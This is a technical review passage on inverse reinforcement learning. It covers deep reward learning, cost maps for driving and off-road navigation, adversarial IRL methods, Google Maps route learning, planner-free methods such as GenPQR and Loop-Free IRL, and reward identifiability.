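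On a simulated highway, where the hidden reward penalised speeding near police, the methods were tested with yes-or-no features. GPIRL was only modestly better than the others on the training roads, but much better on new roads. The other methods had learned rewards that worked on the training roads partly for the wrong reasons.

Wulfmeier and colleagues repeated the Objectworld experiment with a network of two hidden layers and filters one cell wide. In their demonstrations, 30 per cent of the actions were random. The maximum entropy model assumes that mistakes are less likely the more reward they lose, so the learners' model of the demonstrator was somewhat wrong. The network and GPIRL both came much closer to the true reward than the linear method. GPIRL needed fewer demonstrations to do this, but the network caught up as the number of demonstrations grew. The results were similar on training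 and transfer maps, and with either kind of feature. Although the network needed more data, its computation per query doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations.

### Counting blue cells

The network's advantage was clearest on Binaryworld, which Wulfmeier and colleagues devised for the same paper. Each cell is randomly red or blue, and its features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise, so the colour of any single cell is a poor predictor of the reward.

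Choi and Kim's method, which uses logical rules, performed poorly in this test because the reward depends on every cell in the block. Changing one red cell to blue can turn a rewarded pattern into a penalised one, so a rule that ignores any of the nine cells may treat the two patterns as the same. Wulfmeier and colleagues calculate that the method would need 512 (2⁹) rules to represent the reward accurately, one for each possible pattern.

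The Gaussian process uses a kernel based on matching features, which is a poor measure of whether two patterns have similar rewards. A pattern with four blue cells and one with five may differ in a single cell but have opposite rewards, while two patterns with four blue cells each may differ in eight of the nine cells but have the same reward. GPIRL recovered the reward of some patterns that appeared in the demonstrations, but it was inaccurate on patterns that didn't, and its reward map was too smooth.

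A network can represent this reward compactly because its hidden units can count. If m is the number of blue cells, the function

max(0, m − 3) − 3 max(0, m − 4) + 3 max(0, m − 5) − max(0, m − 6)

equals 1 for m = 4, −1 for m = 5 and 0 for every other number from 0 to 9. Four hidden units are therefore enough. The trained network was considerably better than the other methods on both training and transfer maps, and with 128 demonstrations its reward map closely matched the true one.

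This result shows that the right kind of flexibility matters more than flexibility in general. GPIRL could also represent the Binaryworld reward, given enough support points and demonstrations, but its kernel generalised from each pattern to the wrong neighbours. The researchers chose a reward that suits networks, just as Levine and colleagues chose rewards that don't suit linear models. Neither benchmark shows how often human preferences resemble the rewards in Objectworld or Binaryworld.

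In a further test, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave a five-layer network only the raw map, which records what is in each cell, instead of ready-made features. The first two layers had 3 by 3 filters. With more demonstrations, the network's performance approached that of the network with ready-made features. It couldn't have done better, because the true reward was a direct function of those features. Learned features could have an advantage on camera images or laser scans, where hand-made features discard information.

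### Cost maps for driving in Milton Keynes

In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) tried the method on real laser scans. Over a year, thirteen people drove a modified golf cart on footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. The researchers extracted over 25,000 trajectories, each about 15 metres long, from more than 120 kilometres of driving. They used 95 per cent for training and the rest for testing.

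The network received a map of 25 by 25 metres, divided into cells 25 centimetres wide. The map gave the average height of the laser returns in each cell, their variance and whether any scan had reached the cell. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared three network designs. The standard network kept the full resolution. The pooling network had a layer that kept only the largest value in each small area, which helps where distant laser returns are sparse but blurs the positions of obstacles. The multi-scale network ran both kinds of processing in parallel and combined their outputs.

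The baseline was the hand-designed cost function the group used on its own vehicles. It treated cells with large height variance as obstacles, widened the obstacles to allow for the size of the cart, and marked unseen ground as impassable.

Without a known reward to compute the expected value difference, Wulfmeier and colleagues measured how improbable each model made the real trajectories and how far its predicted paths lay from the driven ones. They also constructed artificial paths that ended in collisions, set a cost threshold for each map that rejected all of them, and counted how many of the driven paths it rejected too. Lower is better in every column:

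| Cost map | Negative log-probability | Distance from driven path | Driven paths rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 47.1 |
| Pooling network | 69.73 | 0.230 | 100 |
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 20.6 |
| Hand-designed | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44.1 |
| Multi-scale network, tilted scanner | 69.35 | 0.267 | 52.5 |
| Hand-designed, tilted scanner | 89.40 | 0.432 | 97.1 |

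All three networks predicted where people drove better than the hand-designed map did, but only the multi-scale network was better at distinguishing safe paths from collisions. The pooling network's threshold had to be so strict that it rejected every path. A cost map that predicts where people drive therefore may not be able to identify safe paths.

The test trajectories may also have been too easy. The researchers cut 25,000 pieces of 15 metres from about 120 kilometres, so an average stretch appears in roughly three pieces. They then split the pieces at random into training and test sets. Many test pieces probably overlapped with training pieces, so the figures are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar streets.

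The last two rows of the table concern a laser scanner whose assumed angle was slightly wrong. An error of as little as one degree makes distant flat ground look uneven, so the hand-designed map filled with obstacles that weren't there. The network learned from people who had driven over such ground, so it could treat the false pattern as passable. This shows robustness to an error already present in the training data, but a scanner that slipped after training would be a harder test.

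The learned cost maps were vague around obstacles. People mostly drive along the middle of a path, so the data contained little about the ground close to walls and bollards. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest adding examples of collisions, or having an expert correct the planner in the situations it gets into, as in DAGGER. Some of the cost maps they show also leave out pedestrians who are clearly visible in the laser data. They regard this as useful, because a separate part of their planner deals with moving obstacles. But treating such a map as a complete account of the drivers' preferences would wrongly suggest that they didn't care about avoiding pedestrians.

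The group extended this work in a 2017 journal article, *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning*. Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula (2024) later applied the approach to boats in *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel*. They trained a network on 500 simulated docking runs and added the vessel's speed and rate of turn to its map inputs. A path-planning program provided the demonstrations. The paper presents its results as pictures of plausible routes into empty berths and reports no error rate.

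### Off-road vehicles in 2026

Recent off-road systems still learn cost maps from driving but no longer rely on demonstrations alone. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) uses about four hours of expert driving in a full-size all-terrain vehicle at two sites. Its network combines laser data with features from large pretrained vision models. It adopts the maximum entropy objective but, like LEARCH, compares the expert's path with a single planned path instead of summing over all paths.

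The main addition is a second task. From what the vehicle has sensed so far, the network also has to predict the complete local map, including ground that is still hidden. The correct answer comes from the vehicle's own recordings, which show what it saw later in the drive, so nobody has to label anything. To test whether this helps, Triest and colleagues compared several systems on recorded drives and then sent four of them round a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres. In the table, path error is the distance between the planned and driven paths, and interventions include collisions:

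| Cost map | Path error, main site | Path error, second site | Collisions | Interventions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with map prediction | 1.394 | 1.399 | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
| Same network, cautious setting | – | – | 0 | 1 | 4.49 |
| Hand-designed formula, learned coefficients | 1.455 | 1.397 | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |
| Small network, demonstrations only | 1.525 | 1.496 | 1 | 4 | 4.33 |
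| Large network, demonstrations only | 1.774 | 1.540 | – | – | – |

The networks that learned from demonstrations alone had the largest path errors at both sites, and the large one did worse than the small one. Triest and colleagues conclude that large networks are difficult to train from demonstrations alone. The hand-designed formula, with coefficients tuned by IRL, also used predicted maps. It did about as well as the main network at the second site, which supplied no training data. A variant that computed costs from the predicted maps did slightly better than both, with errors of 1.304 and 1.385. Most of the improvement over demonstrations alone therefore seems to come from better maps rather than a more flexible cost function.

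The course had traffic cones, which were absent from the training data. The main network gave them too low a cost, and the vehicle drove into them. The network predicts a range of possible costs for each cell. In the cautious setting, the planner assumes a cost from the upper end wherever that range is wide, and with this setting the vehicle went round the cones. The counts come from too few runs to rank the systems reliably, but the collisions clearly show that a learned cost can be wrong for objects absent from the demonstrations.

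Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, avoid IRL, objecting that it needs a model of the demonstrator and has to solve a planning problem in every round of training. They use 1,130 kilometres of public GPS traces from unknown vehicles, whereas the 13 drivers in Milton Keynes all drove the same cart. They train a network on satellite images, aerial laser scans and maps, treating ground that someone drove over as passable and all other ground as unknown. IRL infers more, because it raises the cost of ground that the model predicted the driver would use but the driver didn't.

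On 356 held-out trajectories, the closest of four routes planned on the learned map was 61.3 metres from the driven route, by a measure based on the largest gap between the two paths. The distance was 68.4 metres for a hand-designed map whose weights the researchers had tuned separately for each site. They didn't include maximum entropy deep IRL in the comparison, so the results don't show which way of learning is better.

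Their other test compared the map's ratings of popular and little-used routes between the same two points. On a scale from 0 to 1, a network trained on the traces alone rated the popular routes only 0.019 higher on average. Adding known roads and trails, past traces, and rules of thumb about slope, height and surface from the laser scans widened the gap to 0.200. The network had learned very little from the traces alone about the terrain beyond the driven paths. Viswanath and colleagues also note that matching driven routes measures agreement with people's choices, which are partly habit.

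## Training deep rewards without repeated exact planning

Each time the weights of Wulfmeier and colleagues' deep network change during training, the learner has to plan again by running soft value iteration over the whole map. This is practical on the Milton Keynes maps, which have 100 by 100 cells. But a robot arm with seven joints has a position and a speed for each joint, and dividing each of these 14 numbers into only ten levels would give 10¹⁴ states. The learner also rarely knows the transition probabilities for an arm that pushes, slides or pours things. Road networks have simple transitions, but they may have hundreds of millions of road segments, and the learner has to plan separately for each destination.

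Researchers have replaced exact planning with sampled paths, a classifier, a shorter planning horizon and, most recently, a few regressions that need no planner. Some of these methods return a reward, while others return a policy or a value function, which may not contain a usable reward.

### Estimating the partition function from samples

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, keep the maximum entropy objective and estimate the partition function Z, the sum of exp(−C(P)) over all paths, from a sample of paths. For any distribution q that gives every path some probability,

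Z = Σ q(P) × [exp(−C(P)) / q(P)],

which is the average of exp(−C(P)) / q(P) over paths drawn from q. The learner can therefore draw some paths and average this ratio. Dividing by q(P) corrects for drawing some paths more often than others, a technique called importance sampling.

In the three-route example with a cost of 1 per cell, Z is exp(−5) + 2 exp(−4), or 0.0434. Suppose q gives the road a probability of 0.5 and each alternative 0.25. A road sample contributes exp(−5) / 0.5 = 0.0135, and a sample of either alternative contributes exp(−4) / 0.25 = 0.0733. Two road samples and one of each alternative average 0.0434, which matches Z. But if q gives the rocks a probability of only 0.01, most small batches contain no rock samples and give too low an estimate. When a rock sample appears, it contributes 1.83, or 42 times the true Z.

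The best q makes each path's probability proportional to exp(−C(P)), because every sample then contributes exactly Z. Unfortunately, this is the soft-optimal policy that the learner was trying not to compute. Guided Cost Learning approaches it gradually. A policy supplies the samples, and after each batch the learner updates the cost and then improves the policy by one step towards the minimum of

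E[C(P)] − H(q),

where H(q) is the policy's entropy. The minimum is the best sampling distribution for the current cost. The cost update follows the gradient

(1/N) Σ ∂C(Dᵢ)/∂θ − Σ wⱼ ∂C(Pⱼ)/∂θ / Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(−C(Pⱼ)) / q(Pⱼ).

This is again a demonstrated average minus an expected one, except that the expected one now comes from weighted samples.

The policy step fits a simple linear model of the motion to recent samples at each time step, so it doesn't need a model of the robot's physics. It then computes a better controller for the linear model and limits how far the controller may change in one round. This limit keeps the policy from following the poor cost estimates of the early rounds too closely.

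The samples must also include the demonstrations. If a batch contained only trees and rocks, the estimate of Z would not depend on the cost of the road, so the learner could improve its objective without limit by lowering that cost. Finn and colleagues report that this kind of failure was frequent with small batches until they added the demonstrations to the samples.

### Regularisers and robot experiments

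A neural network can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, and a penalty on the size of its weights is often too blunt, since some weights affect the cost far more than others. Guided Cost Learning adds two penalties on how the cost cₜ changes with time t along a path:

Σ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²

Σ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]²

The first penalty discourages abrupt changes in the slope of the cost. The second applies to demonstrations of tasks that end in a goal, such as putting down a plate. Its stated purpose is to make the cost fall steadily as the robot approaches the goal, but the printed formula penalises only rises of more than 1 per step. Both penalties add assumptions about the task that don't come from the demonstrations. The second would be better suited to a robot reaching for a cup than to one that has to cross rough ground on the way to its destination.

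In simulation, Finn and colleagues tested the method on steering around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm and inserting a peg with a seven-joint arm. It generally handled harder tasks than earlier sampling methods, which draw all their samples from one fixed distribution and usually didn't improve when given more samples.

The researchers then used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. A person guided its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks: placing a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds into a cup. Their own attempt at a hand-written cost for the first task had made the robot so forceful that it cracked a plate. For the second task, the robot could find the target cup only through features learned from camera images. The success rates were:

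| Task and cost function | Earlier sampling method (%) | Guided Cost Learning, policy from training (%) | New policy trained on the finished cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pouring, neural network | 10 | 84.7 | 34 |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0 | 0 | – |

The pouring task needed an expressive cost, since the version without hidden layers never succeeded. But the 84.7 per cent success rate came from a policy trained with the cup in its new position while the cost was still changing. When the researchers fixed the learned cost and trained a new policy on it, success fell to 34 per cent. They explain that the cost describes the task well only near the demonstrations and the sampled paths, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost in such cases. A robot's success at pouring is therefore weak evidence that its cost function captures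 the goal of the task.

### Adversarial training

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train two models against each other. A generator produces artificial data, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given item is real. In imitation learning the generator is the policy, and the real items are demonstrations. If p is the demonstrators' distribution over paths, q is the policy's, and half of the paths come from each, the best possible discriminator outputs

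D(P) = p(P) / [p(P) + q(P)].

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, point out that the learner can usually calculate q(P), because it designed the policy. Only p is unknown, and the maximum entropy model supplies a form for it:

D(P) = [exp(−C(P))/Z] / [exp(−C(P))/Z + q(P)].

Training this classifier turns out to be the same as Guided Cost Learning. The derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to a parameter θ of the cost is

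E_p[∂C/∂θ] − E_p[D ∂C/∂θ] − E_q[D ∂C/∂θ].

The first term is the average over demonstrations. The other two estimate the average under the cost model, using an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, with D in the role of the importance weights. The value of Z that minimises the loss is likewise an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. For its part, the policy minimises the average of log(1 − D) − log D, which works out as

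E[C(P)] − H(q) + log Z.

Since log Z doesn't depend on the policy, this is the policy's objective in Guided Cost Learning.

Finn and colleagues also explain why learning a cost first can produce better behaviour than fitting a policy directly to the demonstrations. Suppose half of the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, and the policy can represent only a single bell-shaped distribution of steering angles. Maximum likelihood fits that distribution to both groups at once, which centres it on the tree. A flexible cost can be low on both sides and high in the middle, so a policy that minimises it will settle on one side.

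### GAIL and the vanishing discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses an ordinary discriminator that classifies single state-action pairs and doesn't include the policy's own probabilities. The policy earns more reward for pairs that the discriminator rates as likely to come from demonstrations. GAIL returns a policy and needs no transition probabilities, but the policy has to be run in the environment or a simulator during training.

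If training succeeds completely, p and q are equal and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Suppose, as before, that eight people in ten take the road and one takes each alternative, and that each route is a single action. Once the policy reproduces these shares, GAIL's discriminator gives all three routes the same score, so a planner that used the score as a reward would rank them equally. In practice the scores may still differ a little, but the differences reflect the policy's remaining errors, not the demonstrators' preferences.

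The discriminator with a built-in cost avoids this. It also outputs one half at the end, but only because exp(−C)/Z equals q, so the cost is −log q plus a constant. The road therefore costs log 8 less than each alternative, as in the maximum entropy fit.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* was not meant to solve this problem. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that Ho and Ermon explicitly bypass recovering a reward, so they don't analyse the reward their method learns. Ho and Ermon's experiments measured how well the policies performed on simulated control tasks.

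### AIRL and its shaping term

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) set out to keep the reward. Their method, which they present in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (AIRL), puts the policy's probabilities back into the discriminator but applies it to single steps, because judgements of whole paths give noisy updates:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)].

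When the policy matches the demonstrators, D is one half and f equals log π(a | s), which makes f a poor reward for new situations. In the three-route example, a demonstrator with costs of 1 per road cell and 2 per other cell has a choice only at the fork, where log π is −0.095 for the road and −3.095 for each alternative. After the fork, log π is 0. A robot with f as its reward would therefore prefer the road by 3, however long the road was. On the later map, where the road takes 9 cells, the robot would still take it, although the demonstrator's costs favour leaving it.

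AIRL therefore splits f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward to keep, and the part with h is a shaping term that can absorb long-term consequences. When actions have certain outcomes, soft value iteration with a discount factor γ gives

log π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s),

so g = r and h = V satisfy the formula exactly. After training, the researcher discards h. This solution is the only one, up to a constant, under restrictive conditions, including that the true reward depends only on the state.

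Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one simulated environment, fixing it, and training a new policy in a changed environment. In one test they moved a wall in a maze so that the agent had to go round the other way, and in another they disabled two legs of a four-legged robot so that it needed a new gait. With rewards that depended only on the state, the new policy succeeded in the maze and made progress with the disabled robot. Rewards that also depended on the action failed in both tests. The tasks suited state-only rewards because the aim was to reach a place or move forward. AIRL avoids exact planning, but it still alternates between reward and policy updates.

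### Shorter planning horizons in Google Maps

A reward has a practical advantage over a policy for route recommendation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* explains that a learned cost for each road segment works for every destination. Google can compute the costs once, store them and answer each request with a fast graph search. A policy or value function would have to cover every combination of position and destination, and the server would have to evaluate it at every step of every route.

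Such a cost is hard to train. The Google researchers had a road network of 200 million states and 110 million training trips. They split the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also merged chains of road segments that offered no choice of turn and split junctions with many exits. These two changes to the network together made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy.

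Their main change to the algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), combines maximum-margin planning's fast planner with the random policy of maximum entropy. For each demonstrated trip it follows these steps:

1. Find the cost of the cheapest remaining route from every segment to the destination with Dijkstra's algorithm.
2. Starting from these values, run H rounds of soft value iteration. This gives a random policy that weighs all routes for the next H steps and assumes the cheapest route after that.
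3. From each point on the demonstrated trip, follow this policy for H steps and then the cheapest route.
4. Compare the resulting visits with those that follow when the driver's actual next turn comes first, and use the difference as the gradient.

With H = 0, the method is maximum-margin planning, provided the costs include the margin. With H = 1, the probability of a turn depends on the best route after it, as in the action-based model of the taxi experiment. With unlimited H, it is the maximum entropy method.

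The choice of H affects the predictions as well as the speed. Suppose the woods in the three-route example contain two equally costly tracks that separate one cell after the fork. With H = 1, the model counts only the better continuation through the woods, so the road's probability at cost 1 per cell is 0.155. With H = 2 or more, it counts both tracks, and the road's probability falls to 0.109.

A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes in the Google tests, and training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that drivers may also consider many options nearby and approximate the rest, but they didn't test this separately. When costs are near zero, loops can cause infinite sums, which had produced sudden jumps in the loss during maximum entropy training. A finite horizon avoids these sums.

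They compared methods and reward models on trips in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the percentage of driving routes that the lowest-cost path reproduced exactly:

| Training method | Linear | Neural network | One parameter per road segment | Network plus segment parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Horizon of 1 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
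| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The largest model has about 360 million parameters worldwide, nearly all of which are adjustments to individual road segments. The neural network has only 144,000. The network improved on the linear model by at most one percentage point, while the segment parameters added about four to six. RHIP led the next best method by about 0.2 points, which the paper reports as significant at p < 0.122, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

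Segment parameters can also correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The model learned a large bonus for that segment, which cancelled the error. The bonus improves the routes, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer roads with gates. The researchers split the trips into training and test sets by date within the same two weeks, so most busy roads probably appeared in both. The model can't learn a segment parameter for a road without trips, but the features of a linear model or a network still apply there.

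The segment parameters alone also gave poor probabilities. Under maximum entropy training, they picked the right route more often than the linear model, but the average negative log-probability of real routes was 26.7, against 4.4 for the linear model. Adding the network lowered it to 2.9. A cost function can therefore be good at ranking the best route first and still give a very poor estimate of how strongly people prefer it.

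The final worldwide driving model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It reproduced 49.6 per cent of routes exactly, compared with 42.8 per cent for Google's hand-designed cost function, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The relative gain for two-wheelers was 24 per cent, measured only in the test areas because worldwide data didn't exist.

### Learning action values instead of rewards

Other researchers have tried to remove the inner planning problem altogether. Arora and Doshi describe an early attempt, SCIRL, that trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions. The classifier scores each action by a weighted sum of the feature totals expected after it, and the same weights define the reward. A later version, CSI, uses regression when the transition probabilities are unknown.

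More recent methods rely on the soft value iteration equations for causal entropy. Kang gives the version with a discount factor γ, in which

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing with the same policy. As before, V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over the actions, and log π(a | s) is Q(s, a) − V(s). Finding Q from r takes many rounds of value iteration, but finding r from Q takes one subtraction:

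r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

In *IQ-Learn* (2021), Garg and colleagues therefore train a network for Q. When there are few possible actions, the policy can be computed directly from Q. With continuous actions, the sum in V is hard to compute, so the learner trains a separate policy to help estimate it.

The maximum entropy objective compares the best achievable value under a reward with what the demonstrator collects. Written in terms of Q, the loss for one demonstration is

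V(s₀) − Σ γᵗ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)].

Each V(sₜ₊₁) in the sum pairs up with the Q of the next step, which leaves

−Σ γᵗ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] = −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

This is the behavioural cloning loss with later steps discounted, so on its own it would only train the learner to copy actions. IQ-Learn adds a penalty on the size of the implied rewards, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), and this penalty links the values of successive states. The method returns a value function and a policy. Its reward is a by-product that depends on both the penalty and the demonstrations.

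### One classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates copying actions from recovering a reward. Its later revision calls the method GenPQR. The method first uses ordinary classification to estimate log π(a | s) from the demonstrations. These log-probabilities are already a reward that explains the behaviour, as the AIRL example showed, and the paper proves that they suffice for comparing two policies in the same environment with the same discount. But they can be wrong once the environment changes.

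To choose one reward among those that fit, the researcher has to supply outside information: for every state, the average reward g(s) over some chosen distribution of actions μ. The simplest case is a single reference action, such as doing nothing, with a known reward of zero. Given this, the second step solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from μ,

and the reward is

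r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s).

Solving the equation for Q is much easier than planning because μ never changes and there is no search for the best action. The learner starts with Q = 0, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition and fits a regression to the results. It then repeats the computation and the fit a few times.

If each route in the three-route example is a single action with no decisions after it, the future term disappears. The log-probabilities of the road and the trees, −0.095 and −3.095, differ by 3, so the road costs 3 less than the trees, but this difference doesn't determine what either route costs. If the researcher knows that the trees cost 8, then the road costs 5. If the figure for the trees is wrong, every route's cost is off by the same amount. In a longer problem, such errors can differ between states.

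GenPQR assumes that the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model and sometimes takes every action in every state. It also needs a known discount factor and data that cover the states and actions that μ would reach. The paper bounds the reward error by

√C₁ × {error in Q + [1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)] × error in log π},

where C₁ and C₂ measure how poorly the data cover μ. Even with perfect coverage, where both equal 1, a discount of 0.9 multiplies the error in log π by 10. If the reference action is one that the demonstrator takes 1 per cent of the time, √C₁ alone is at least 10. Demonstrators who almost never make mistakes also cause trouble, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is hard to estimate.

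The regressions can use any standard method, including boosted trees. In the main comparison, the researchers used simulated problems with five actions, 1,000 training trajectories of ten steps and 100 repetitions:

| Method | Mean squared error of the reward | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, neural network | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR, boosted trees | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| DeepPQR | 0.79 | 0.69 |
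| AIRL, state-only reward | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| Log-probabilities as reward | 3.40 | 0.37 |

DeepPQR, a 2020 method that requires a single reference action, took its action probabilities from AIRL. With those same probabilities, GenPQR's neural version had an error of 0.63, so part of GenPQR's lead came from better action probabilities. Boosted trees did much worse than neural networks here, but the experiment doesn't show that trees are unsuitable. They had less chance to converge, because they ran for four rounds of regression and the networks ran for eight. At a discount of 0.9, the bound on the error from starting at zero falls to 66 per cent of its original size after four rounds and to 43 per cent after eight.

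AIRL got this result because its state-only reward could not represent the true reward, which depended on the action. The reference action earned zero in every state, while other actions earned more or less than zero. The test also favours GenPQR because the demonstrators followed its assumed model exactly and the researchers knew the reference action's reward.

GenPQR can also use records of states and outcomes that don't include the actions taken. It estimates the average reward in each state from these records. In a problem with 20 actions, adding 5,000 of these trajectories reduced the error from 0.44 to 0.21.

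### Recovering a reward from a diffusion policy

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, also train the components in sequence, but for continuous actions such as joint movements. They start with a diffusion policy, a network that learns to turn random noise into the demonstrator's actions by removing the noise in small steps. To do this, it has to learn which direction to change an action in to make it more probable, given by the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to the action.

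In the maximum entropy model, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), leaving out a scale factor and a reference policy. V doesn't depend on the action, so it disappears from the gradient:

∇ₐ log π(a | s) = ∇ₐ Q(s, a).

The diffusion policy therefore gives the slope of Q around the demonstrated actions, without any planning. The method recovers the reward in three stages:

1. Train a network for Q whose slope matches the diffusion policy's and which scores each demonstrated action above slightly altered copies by a margin. Then fit V by regression.
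2. Estimate an offset b(s) for each state and add it to Q, then fit V again.
3. Compute Q(s, a) − γV(s′) for each recorded transition and train a reward network on the results.

The second stage is necessary because the slope of a function determines it only up to a constant. If log π(a | s) has the slope 2 − a, then Q could be −(a − 2)²/2 plus any number, which may differ from state to state. Chen and colleagues choose offsets that keep the implied rewards small and give states where the task has ended a value of zero. The reference reward in GenPQR has the same purpose, but it can be a fact about the task, while the preference for small rewards is built into the algorithm. Leaving out the offset reduced performance in all the tested tasks.

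The method learns from recorded data alone, but in addition to demonstrations it needs transitions recorded under the reference policy, which could, for example, act at random. Collecting these transitions is easy in a simulator but could be risky on a real vehicle.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three simulated mazes, a kitchen task for a robot arm, a hand that turns a pen, and pushing a T-shaped block into position. They compared each learned reward with the true one on the same states and actions. The table shows averages over the six tasks, and training times for two of them:

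| Method | Correlation | Rank correlation | Hours, large maze | Hours, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-Free IRL | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| ML-IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 | 13.33 | 18.42 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 6.88 | 9.55 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 0.71 | 3.05 | 3.33 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 10.88 | 13.72 |

ML-IRL alternates between reward and policy updates under a maximum likelihood objective, and DRAIL is a version of GAIL that uses a diffusion model as its discriminator. Loop-Free IRL was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor on each task, including the time to train the diffusion policy. IQ-Learn was slower than AIRL on every task even though it has no separate reward to train, so the speed of these methods depends heavily on implementation and training budget.

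In the mazes and the kitchen, new policies trained on the learned rewards did as well as or better than the competing methods in most settings. However, these policies acted in the same environments where the demonstrations were collected, unlike the policies in AIRL's transfer tests. Results were worse with a half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the slope of Q is reliable only near actions that the demonstrator took.

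## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so GenPQR requires a known average reward in every state, and Loop-Free IRL relies on a preference for small rewards. Even a learner with unlimited demonstrations from one environment, known transition probabilities and discount factor, and an exactly correct model of how the demonstrator chooses can recover the demonstrator's policy perfectly but not the reward. Research on identifiability examines which changes to a reward would leave it consistent with unlimited data of a given kind.

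### The theorem for one environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model. Take any function v that gives each state a number. There is then exactly one reward that makes the demonstrator's policy π soft-optimal and has v as its value function:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

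The policy does not restrict v, so the reward has as many free numbers as there are states. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells with four actions per cell, the reward consists of 40,000 numbers. The policy provides only 30,000 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so 10,000 remain undetermined.

The proof that nothing else remains open is short. In the causal entropy model, log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). If two rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy, subtracting one equation from the other gives

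r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], where Φ = V₁ − V₂.

A change of this form is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Conversely, adding such a term to a reward raises Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the action probabilities stay the same. Without a discount, the terms cancel along a path except at its two ends, so the total reward of every route between the same start and goal changes by the same amount. Kang traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economic models of people's choices over time.

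The demonstrations therefore show how attractive each action is compared with the others in the same state, but not how much of that attraction comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows. Setting v to zero gives log π(a | s) as the reward, which attributes all of the attraction to the immediate reward.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can also change freely wherever the demonstrator has no chance of going. A maximum entropy demonstrator takes every available action with some probability, so with unlimited data these are only the places that no policy could reach, such as an island without a bridge. Each trip in the paper's model has a fixed number of steps, so places too far away to reach in that time also count. If someone later builds a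 bridge, the robot can only infer the island's reward from similar ground elsewhere.

### A demonstrator who never makes mistakes

Suppose the true cost in the three-route example is 1 for each road cell and 3 for every other cell. The road route then costs 5, and the tree and rock routes cost 12 each. A maximum entropy demonstrator takes the road with probability 0.998 and goes through the trees on about one trip in 1,100. With unlimited trips, the learner can measure the ratio of road trips to tree trips and work out that the tree route costs 7 more than the road.

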